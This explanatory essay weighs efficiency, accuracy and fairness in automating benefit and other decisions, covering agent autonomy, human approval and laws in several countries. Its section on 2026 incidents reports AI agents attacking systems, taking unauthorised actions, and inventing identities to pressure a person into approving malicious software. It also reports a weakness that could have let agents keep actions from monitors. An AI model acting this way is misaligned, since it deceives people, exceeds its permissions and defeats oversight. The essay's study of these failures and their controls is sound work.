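Suppose that during a backlog at the benefits agency, each extra review causes $15 worth of waiting. A review then costs $35 in all, so it has to reduce the error rate by more than 7 points to be worthwhile. Reviewing the average claim that the software is unsure about doesn't achieve that. Under the rule, the software now decides these claims and gets 17% of them wrong, even though caseworkers would do better. That may be the least bad choice for a week. If it goes on for a year, the agency makes 1,400 extra errors because it employs too few people, possibly without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

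The harm from a backlog depends largely on what happens to people while they wait. If HMRC had kept paying child benefit during its enquiries, then even with the same backlog, the government would have made some wrong payments but eligible families would not have lost income.

### Which groups gain

Waits at the benefits agency would also fall unevenly on the two groups. Under selective automation, 60% of group B's claims go to a caseworker, compared with about 16% of group A's, so members of group B are nearly four times as likely to wait for a person.

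They get better decisions than under either alternative. But compared with the caseworkers' decisions, the error rate falls by 4.6 percentage points for group A and only 2.2 for group B, because the software has high confidence on many more of group A's claims.

Group B's gain depends on the software being equally reliable for both groups on high-confidence claims. Suppose instead that it gets 12% of group B's high-confidence claims wrong and about 1.5% of group A's. The overall error rate on these claims is still 2%, and the agency still makes 3,600 errors and spends $2.2m. But across all claims, group A's error rate is now 2.8% and group B's is 10.8%, so only group A benefits, and group B is worse off than when caseworkers decided everything.

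Requiring a higher confidence score before automating a claim might not help, because it would send caseworkers more low-scoring claims and miss errors in claims with high scores. The agency has to measure errors separately for each group within its high-confidence claims. With those measurements, the deferral rule would favour reviewing all 4,000 of group B's high-confidence claims, since caseworkers would reduce the error rate by 4.5 percentage points. The reviews would cost $80,000 and prevent 180 errors that would otherwise cost $90,000.

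Routing people by group membership would raise its own objections, and the agency can often avoid it by finding out what the software gets wrong. If the software misreads seasonal earnings, for instance, the agency can send every claim with seasonal earnings to a caseworker, whatever the claimant's group, until someone fixes the fault.

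## AI agents that act without asking for approval

Selective automation treats each case as one decision and sends it to either software or a person, but an AI agent makes a series of decisions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in an environment it can't fully predict. At the benefits agency, ordinary software would score a claim. An agent told to settle the claim might look up income records, email an employer, correct an address, calculate the award and send the payment, choosing each action based on the result of the last.

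One instruction to an AI agent can authorise many decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

### How errors build up

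If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task without error. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Real errors aren't independent. If they cluster in difficult tasks, more than 37% of tasks will be free of errors, but the others will contain several each. An agent may also notice its own mistakes, and if it repairs half of them, the figure rises to 61%. But one early mistake can spoil the later steps. If the agent opens the file of another claimant with the same name at step 3, it can carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still pay the wrong person.

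Checking the agent's work along the way limits this damage. Suppose a reviewer catches every error and the agent can redo its work without harm. With one check at the end, the agent needs about 273 steps on average to produce a correct result, because it usually has to start again. With a check every ten steps, it repeats only the ten steps that contain an error and needs about 111 on average, but the reviewer makes about 11 checks instead of about three.

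### Approval at every step

Having a person approve every action would stop errors soonest, but it would use up much of the saving from automation. Suppose a caseworker takes 30 minutes to decide a claim, at the usual cost of $20, and an agent needs 20 actions to do the same work. If the caseworker spends 45 seconds checking each proposed action, the checks take 15 minutes and cost $10. At five seconds each, they cost only about $1, but five seconds is too short to compare a payslip with a tax record.

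Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual requests.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and also requiring the testers' approval would have stopped only six more.

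Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. Programmers protecting their own files might do better, but they would have to do much better to change the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

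### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues sort agents into five levels by how much the underlying model controls. The examples here apply their levels to the benefits agency.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Summarises a claimant's letter |
| Router | Which of several set paths to follow | Sends the letter to payments or appeals |
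| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Chooses a database and searches it |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Gathers evidence until the file is complete |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes and runs its own program for paying claims |

They then examine how 14 values fare as the level rises. On accuracy, language models make mistakes at every level, but at higher levels a wrong output can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong actions. On consistency, an agent isn't affected by mood or hunger, but language models can respond differently to similar situations, and this variation grows as the model controls more. An agency that replaced fixed rules with an agent could therefore lose some of the equal treatment it gained from automation.

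Giving an agent more autonomy lets it get more done if it is accurate, but if it isn't, people have to correct a long series of mistakes. More autonomy mostly makes agents less safe, because actions that look harmless individually can combine to cause harm, and because agents keep finding new ways to act that limits set in advance may not cover. However, robots could spare people from dangerous work such as bomb disposal.

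Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They favour partial autonomy, with people keeping some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

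A riskier design can still be the better choice if its benefits are large enough. Mitchell and colleagues accept that assistance and efficiency can grow with autonomy, but they find no clear benefit in the last step, to full autonomy. This is plausible if the last step means removing the constraints, because an agent that writes code inside a sealed environment can already do a great deal of useful work. If so, their conclusion rules out only agents without limits, and leaves open how often an agent that works within limits should have to ask for approval.

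The safety of partial autonomy also depends on how well people check the agent's work. Removing a reviewer increases the share of failures that take effect only if that reviewer would have stopped some of them. Suppose that 1 in 100 of an agent's tasks fails and that review costs $10 a task. If each failure costs $1,000, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of failures prevents $1.36 of harm per task, which is less than the review costs. If each failure costs $100,000, the same reviewer prevents $136 of harm per task. Human approval can therefore be wasteful for routine actions but essential for dangerous ones, even if the reviewer misses the same share of failures in both.

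The missile alarm supports the same conclusion, because acting on it would have caused enormous harm. The people who realized it was false also had independent evidence from other warning systems. But someone who approves an agent's next command often has only the agent's explanation of why it is needed.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Mitchell and colleagues' levels describe what the software can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead classify agents by the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy:

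- an operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help;
- a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time;
- a consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads;
- an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential;
- an observer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene.

The same agent can work at any of these levels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent that can use only a calculator may safely run all day without supervision. An agent that writes and runs code is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but could be at the bottom of this one. A benefits agency that buys a more capable agent doesn't have to give it more autonomy.

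Feng and colleagues accept that full autonomy is sometimes justified. A user who doesn't understand complicated material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided, and an agent in a closed simulation can't harm anyone outside it. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with given tools in a given setting. To find out how much help an agent needs, testers would first run it alone, then gradually increase a user's involvement until the agent met a set standard.

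Such a certificate describes the user's formal role, which may differ from what the user does. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit an inattentive approver.

### What users let agents do

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does before it next stops), compared with 5% for new users.

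Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users prevent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance.

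Anthropic examined about a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where errors can accumulate most. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the work before using it. A benefits office might have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

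Users of OpenAI's agent, Codex, are also delegating more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff and contractors, reports that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Someone supervising three such tasks at once can't follow every action the agents take.

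### The 2026 incidents and pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote their paper. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic then temporarily halted some of its own training because its agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet from test environments.

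OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others took public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

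Hours after this disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It later gave a different reason, saying that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, with internet access blocked. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

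OpenAI gave up efficiency for safety twice here, first by pausing training, which lost it about a week, and then by training models without the internet. It also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The repairs probably matter more than the pause, which only postpones harm unless the company changes something before it restarts.

Further disclosures came in October. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. In a more serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model was very difficult to divert, even after being told that it was on the wrong path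 and was dealing with real people.

That incident shows that an agent may try to deceive the person whose approval it needs, and that telling it to stop may not work. Whoever supervises an agent therefore needs a way to cut off its access without its cooperation.

This evidence does not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Several of the incidents happened in training or testing. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Some critics blame poor security at the companies more than the agents themselves. If they are right, restricting what agents can access should prevent many such incidents.

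### Limits that don't need constant approval

An organisation can restrict an agent in advance and save human approval for actions it can't take back. OpenAI follows roughly this approach in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Codex works inside a bounded workspace with limited network access, an automatic reviewer approves low-risk actions, and the agent stops for riskier ones that the user hasn't sufficiently authorised. The benefits agency might set these limits:

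| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read an income record | No, if the data leak | Access only to records for this claim |
| Draft a letter | Yes | None beyond a log |
| Schedule a payment | Yes, until the money leaves | A day's delay and a daily spending limit |
| Stop a benefit | Only partly | A caseworker's approval |

The action in the last row is only partly reversible because restoring the payment doesn't undo an eviction, so the agency has to judge reversibility from the claimant's position as well as its own. It should also apply the spending limit to the day's total, or an agent allowed to pay up to $100 at a time could make a thousand such payments. Software that the agent can't change has to enforce the limits. Knight Capital's account limit was useless because nothing enforced it.

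If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that asks for approval only before those would make 80 requests per 10,000 actions. Fewer requests should help people pay attention, but may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. People might do better if the request described the consequence, such as "this will stop the claimant's only income on Friday", instead of showing a line of code. Somebody also has to decide which actions count as irreversible, and if the agent does so itself, it can misjudge an irreversible action and take it without asking.

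A log lets staff trace the consequences of an agent's first error and reverse what they can, but it can't prevent that error. It should record the actions themselves, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. The agent must also be unable to avoid the log. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

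How much review an agent needs also depends on how well the organisation can identify its mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records to find the cheapest review policy that met a reliability target. Working alone, two of the agents were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate. To meet a 76% target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, presumably because the second agent's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. With 100,000 cases a year and reviews at $20 each, choosing the slightly less accurate agent would save $192,000 a year.

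## Laws that fix which decisions may be automated

An organisation can loosen the limits it sets for its own software whenever they become inconvenient. Legal limits are harder to loosen, and they also bind organisations that would not have set any. But legislators have to write one rule for thousands of organisations whose software and staff they have never tested, so they rely on rough criteria, such as whether a decision is serious, whether the law leaves room for judgement and whether the decision refuses a request. A more precise rule, such as requiring human review whenever it would cut the chance of error by more than 4 percentage points, would be impractical.

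### Human review on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

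A right to request human review adds little work, because staff see only the cases of people who ask. It protects people whose circumstances the software misread, provided they know about the right and have the energy to use it. Suppose 2,500 of the benefits agency's 5,000 errors under full automation are wrongful refusals. If one in five of the people wrongly refused asks for a review, and reviewers correct half of the errors they see, 250 people get their money and 2,250 do not.

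An organisation can also try to avoid the article by having an employee confirm each result, so that the decision is not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the bank may not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made.

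How strongly a lender relies on a score is a question of fact. A lender could collect a few extra documents and claim to have weighed them, but a regulator could test that claim by checking whether the lender ever departs from the score. If the lender refuses almost everyone below a certain score, whatever else their files contain, the score is determining the outcome.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which organisations may automate a decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. It would also let automation count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. At present, a loan applicant can object that a bank with loan officers doesn't need software to decide. The new wording would remove that objection but keep the right to human intervention. The proposal takes effect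 only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it.

### Permission with safeguards afterwards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions, but they must tell the people affected, let them put their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a decision on a disability benefit would be harder to automate than one on a phone contract.

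The Act gives up very little efficiency, because organisations no longer have to find an exception before automating most decisions. Its protection comes after the decision, which is often good enough for someone refused a phone contract but not for someone who needs money that week.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. This is a better test than whether a person was present, but a minister could weaken it by counting a brief check as meaningful. An organisation can also avoid the Act's safeguards for such decisions by keeping staff in the process. HMRC says its employees suspended child benefit payments by hand, so the rules on automated decisions would presumably not have helped the families affected.

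### No automation where the law leaves discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) give a hypothetical example of the distinction in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate. A computer can check who qualifies for a benefit if everyone listed as a citizen in a database is eligible, but if the benefit is for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody has to judge how likely a person is to become poor.

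Finland's rules, in force since 2023, are similar but allow people and software to each handle part of a case. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules the authority has drawn up in advance. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision must be able to ask for a correction free of charge, and a person must decide that request.

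Laws that bar the automation of discretionary decisions prevent any savings from automating them, even where software would make fewer errors than officials. But these laws also require a person to consider what is unusual about the individual, and they stop programmers from deciding questions of policy.

An authority can comply with these laws and still remove judgement from a decision. Suppose the benefits agency may accept a late claim if there is "good cause". It could issue internal guidance that only a hospital stay counts, then automate the check for a hospital record. Finland's rule makes this especially easy, because the authority itself decides in advance which matters need individual consideration. A legislature can go further and abolish the discretion. Australia's aged-care law fixes the criteria for each level of home support, so a rule like Germany's might not have stopped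 the government from automating that decision.

Germany's restriction does not cover social benefits. These fall under a separate code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

Decisions that involve no discretion can also be unsafe to automate. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit estimating that the system that calculates Australia's age pension underpaid pensioners by A$1.33bn and overpaid them by A$3.67bn between July 2021 and June 2024. Some of these errors may come from out-of-date information rather than faulty software, but a ban on automating discretionary decisions wouldn't prevent either kind.

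New Zealand's government has endorsed the same line in a welfare bill that passed its third reading in May 2026. The minister, Louise Upston, said the ministry would automate decisions that "are straightforward and do not require discretion" (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). The government also promised legal requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight. A minister's statement about how officials will use a power protects people less than a limit in the law, because a later minister can use the power differently.

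### Australia's disability insurance law

Australia moved in the opposite direction in 2026 with a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. As introduced, the bill let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. By 2024 Australian Acts already contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, but Brennan and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed decisions of this kind.

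The bill named some decisions that could be automated, including whether to pay or reject a claim, and let the minister add decisions under any other provision of the NDIS Act. If an added decision involved an evaluative judgement, the minister had to be satisfied that adding it was "appropriate". The government said it could not list every decision because it was still designing some of the computer systems. Brennan and colleagues reply that Parliament should not authorise a system to make decisions if the government can't yet show that it works.

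Only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, so staff who noticed an obvious mistake could not correct it themselves. The chief executive could not delegate this power and had no duty to consider a request to use it. A chief executive who did nothing else, and spent ten minutes on each request, could deal with about 11,000 a year.

The government's explanatory memorandum describes human oversight of the final decision as an appropriate check when a computer makes a recommendation. But Brennan and colleagues found nothing in the bill that required staff to provide this oversight. They also point out that every example of automation in the memorandum involved rejecting a claim.

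Members of Parliament amended these provisions so that the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). This lets people find out that a computer will decide their claims, but a week is too short for outsiders to test the system. An independent review of all the bill's changes will follow in 2029.

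The Senate's amendments did more to prevent another Robodebt. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) states that the agency must tell a participant why it thinks they owe a debt, give them 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover the money. These requirements protect people whether a computer or an official made the mistake.

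Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026), and the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as in force. The department's summaries of the amendments don't mention any change to the power to automate evaluative judgements, so the power probably became law.

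The agency has also planned a new way to assess what support people need. According to Brennan and colleagues, an assessor would interview the participant, but staff could no longer amend the budget that the assessment tool generated. They could only request another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. The spokesperson was confusing collecting the evidence with making the decision, a confusion that also affects the aged-care tool.

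Brennan and colleagues would generally bar computers from exercising discretion, but with an exception for decisions that clearly benefit the person.

### Software may grant but not refuse

California applies a version of that exception to health insurance. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified clinician has to make that judgement. Insurers can still use software to speed up approvals, but they can't comply by leaving a request in a queue, because the law also covers delay.

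The rule makes sense if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval, but it can be expensive. Suppose the benefits agency's software proposes to refuse 20,000 high-confidence claims and is wrong about 2% of them. Checking them all costs $400,000. Even if the caseworkers catch all 400 errors and make none of their own, the agency pays $1,000 for each wrong refusal it prevents. That is more than the usual $500 cost of an error, but good value if the error would lead to an eviction. The rule also does nothing about wrong approvals, which software can now make in large numbers without human review.

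An insurer can nominally comply with such a law by giving one doctor hundreds of proposed refusals a day to review. The doctor's pay and the employer's income may then matter as much as the doctor's qualifications.

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, uses AI to screen certain services that doctors have ordered, either before treatment or before payment. The screening is part of WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in six states on 1 January 2026, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian. Medicare's rules require a licensed clinician to decide on any refusal, but the contractors that run the screening receive a share of the savings their refusals produce.

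A contractor that keeps 15% of the savings earns $1,500 by refusing a $10,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. Its clinicians may be conscientious, but the contractor loses money whenever they overrule a proposed refusal. Medicare also adjusts the payments for quality, which may weaken the incentive to refuse. A flat fee for each case would remove the incentive, and a penalty for every refusal overturned on appeal would make wrong refusals costly.

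Some older American rules protect people from losing benefits they already receive. According to The Contrarian, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it ends their benefits. A 1988 law on computer matching also forbids agencies to cut somebody off because of a match between databases until they have verified the match and let the person respond. Both rules slow the recovery of wrongful payments, but they let eligible people keep their income while officials check. HMRC adopted something similar for child benefit only after it had wrongly suspended thousands of families' payments. According to the article, American agencies often meet these duties only formally, for example by sending a notice whose stated reason is a code that nobody can contest.

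### Bans for one kind of decision

Legislators can also single out decisions with unusually severe consequences. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on software would have needed a person to review its output along with other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, saying it was too broad, and legislators returned to the idea in 2026.

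Such a ban gives up little efficiency, because an employer dismisses far fewer people than it schedules, pays or evaluates. The requirement to look at other information is its most valuable part. A manager who sees only a low productivity score has no reason to disagree with it, but one who also reads the worker's account may learn that a machine was broken.

How well these laws protect workers depends on how they define the decision. If a law covers only dismissal, an employer can still let software stop offering someone shifts until they leave. Extending the law to every decision that affects a worker's income would close that gap, but it would also include much of the routine scheduling that employers most want to automate.

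### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for public benefits, credit and employment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

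The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it preserves much of the saving from automation, though it adds design and staffing costs. It mainly protects safety. A company could nominally comply by providing a stop button and a training slide about automation bias, without ever testing whether overseers notice errors.

The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Meanwhile, agencies and employers are buying systems that may be expensive to redesign. American states have also struggled to keep such rules. According to The Contrarian, the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit in April against a Colorado law that guaranteed notice, explanation and human review in certain sectors, and the state cut the law back within weeks.

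| Rule | Efficiency given up | Value it mainly protects | How to meet it in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, with review on request (GDPR) | Staff time for those who ask | Fairness in unusual cases | Have an employee confirm every score |
| Permission, with safeguards afterwards (UK) | Very little before the decision | Ability to contest a decision | Provide a review that comes too late to help |
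| No automation of discretion (Germany, Finland) | All savings on discretionary decisions | Individual judgement | Turn the discretion into a rigid rule |
| Software may grant but not refuse (SB 1120) | Staff time for every refusal | Safety from wrongful refusal | Give one reviewer hundreds of refusals a day |
| Ban for one kind of decision (SB 7, vetoed) | Staff time for rare, severe decisions | Safety from severe harm | Reach the same result by another route |
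| Design for oversight (AI Act) | Design and training costs | Safety | Add a stop button that nobody has reason to press |

### South Africa's relief grant in court

South Africa's data protection law also restricts purely automated decisions, but the main challenge to the country's largest automated benefit relied on the constitution. That benefit is the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 and which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the system. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications. Software checked each applicant's bank account and government databases for signs of income, and the regulations made its answer final in many cases.

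One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. The software counted a deposit as income even if it was a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. The error resembles Robodebt's, since both systems used an easily obtained figure in place of the one that mattered. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the checks can't capture how people in informal work make a living.

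The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process, though changes to the income limit may explain part of it.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court, citing a 33% error rate in the database checks and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges*). If the 33% means that a third of refusals were wrong, and the people who appealed were typical, about 33 of every 100 appeals should have succeeded, but only one did. Either fewer than 33% of those who appealed had been wrongly refused, or the appeals were failing to correct errors. An appeal that repeats the same bank check on the same account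 will usually give the same result.

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court ruled for the applicants and declared several of the regulations invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports that he found no reasonable justification for making vulnerable people apply only online, and ordered the government to accept applications in person. He also ruled that gifts and one-off payments should not count as income, and ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit progressively.

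The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for the Treasury defended the checks as a safeguard against fraud, accepted that no system is perfect, and said the changes the applicants wanted could cost between R93bn and R139bn a year. The present grant costs about R38bn a year and has some 8.5 million recipients. But the estimate depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, so it is little guide to the cost of letting people apply in person or having an official look at a disputed deposit. The court could reject the increases ordered by the lower court as an intrusion into the budget and still require a fairer way of checking income.

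SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026) reports that the social security agency told the court it had free call centres with human staff and kiosks where people can get help applying. One judge asked whether people who can't afford a mobile phone should have to apply online. Help with the form would let more of them apply, but if the software has counted borrowed money as income, the applicant needs an official with the power to change the result. The court reserved its judgment.

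## Whether these values can be traded against one another

South Africa's judges have to weigh the cost of a fairer income check against the harm of refusing people who qualify. Most organisations face similar choices without a court to make those choices public. The benefits agency knows the cost and error rates of each of its designs, but it still has to decide how much money to spend, or how much accuracy for one group to give up, to improve accuracy for the other.

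### Four decision rules

The agency could add up all the costs, including those its claimants bear, and choose the design with the lowest total. It could choose the design under which the worst-served group does best. It could set minimum standards and pick the cheapest design that meets them. Or it could keep some decisions with humans, however much automation would save.

In the table, the minimum standard is an error rate of no more than 10% in either group, and the closed decisions are refusals.

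| Rule | Choice between caseworkers and full automation | Choice if selective automation is also available |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all costs | Full automation ($2.5m against $6.0m) | Selective automation ($2.2m) |
| Protect the worst-served group | Caseworkers (9% of group B's claims wrong, against 11%) | Selective automation (6.8%) |
| Meet the standard, then save money | Caseworkers | Selective automation |
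| No refusals by software | Caseworkers | Selective automation, with caseworkers also deciding every claim the software would refuse |

If selective automation isn't available, adding up costs favours full automation, while protecting the worst-served group favours caseworkers. Keeping the caseworkers spares group B 200 wrong decisions a year but adds 3,200 for group A and $2.0m in labour. As a compromise, the agency could count errors in group B more heavily when it adds up the costs, but they would have to count more than 36 times as much as group A's for caseworkers to have the lower total. Some extra weight is reasonable if people in group B are poorer and lose more from a refusal, but a factor of 36 would be hard to defend.

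Selective automation removes most of this conflict. It has a lower total cost, fewer total errors and a lower error rate for each group than caseworkers alone, so the agency can prefer it without deciding how much one value is worth in terms of another. But the example leaves out factors such as the risk that a faulty rule affects thousands of claims at once, and whatever claimants gain from being heard. Selective automation saves $3.8m a year compared with caseworkers, so software faults would have to add an average of 7,600 wrong decisions a year, at $500 each, to cancel the saving. The agency can't compare the saving with what claimants gain from being heard unless it first puts a price on that gain.

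An agency that cared only about making outcomes as equal as possible would instead keep the caseworkers, even though both groups would get more wrong decisions. The gap between the groups' error rates is 1.1 percentage points with caseworkers and 3.6 with selective automation. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* distinguishes this theory of fairness from those that maximise overall benefit or do the most for the worst-off.

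Minimum standards are easy to publish and audit, but which designs pass depends heavily on where the agency sets them. If the agency allowed an error rate of 12%, full automation would pass too, and an agency that looked only at labour costs would choose it. If it allowed only 5%, none of the three designs would pass, and the agency would still have to decide claims while it looked for a better one.

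Reserving decisions for people also costs money. When the software has high confidence in its decision on a claim, using a caseworker instead adds $20 in labour and $27.50 in errors, or $47.50 in total. Reserving 20,000 such refusals a year for caseworkers would therefore cost the agency $950,000. Nearly all of those claims deserve refusal, so most of the added errors would be payments to people who don't qualify. Someone who believes that no machine should refuse a person help may think this is worth the money, although the agency could spend it on faster appeals instead.

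### Values without a common scale

These calculations use a price of $500 for every wrong decision. According to the Nuffield Foundation report, cost-benefit analysis can inform a choice but should not settle it, because the numbers can hide contested judgements. Using the same $500 for every error hides the judgement that a wrong refusal is no worse than a wrong payment.

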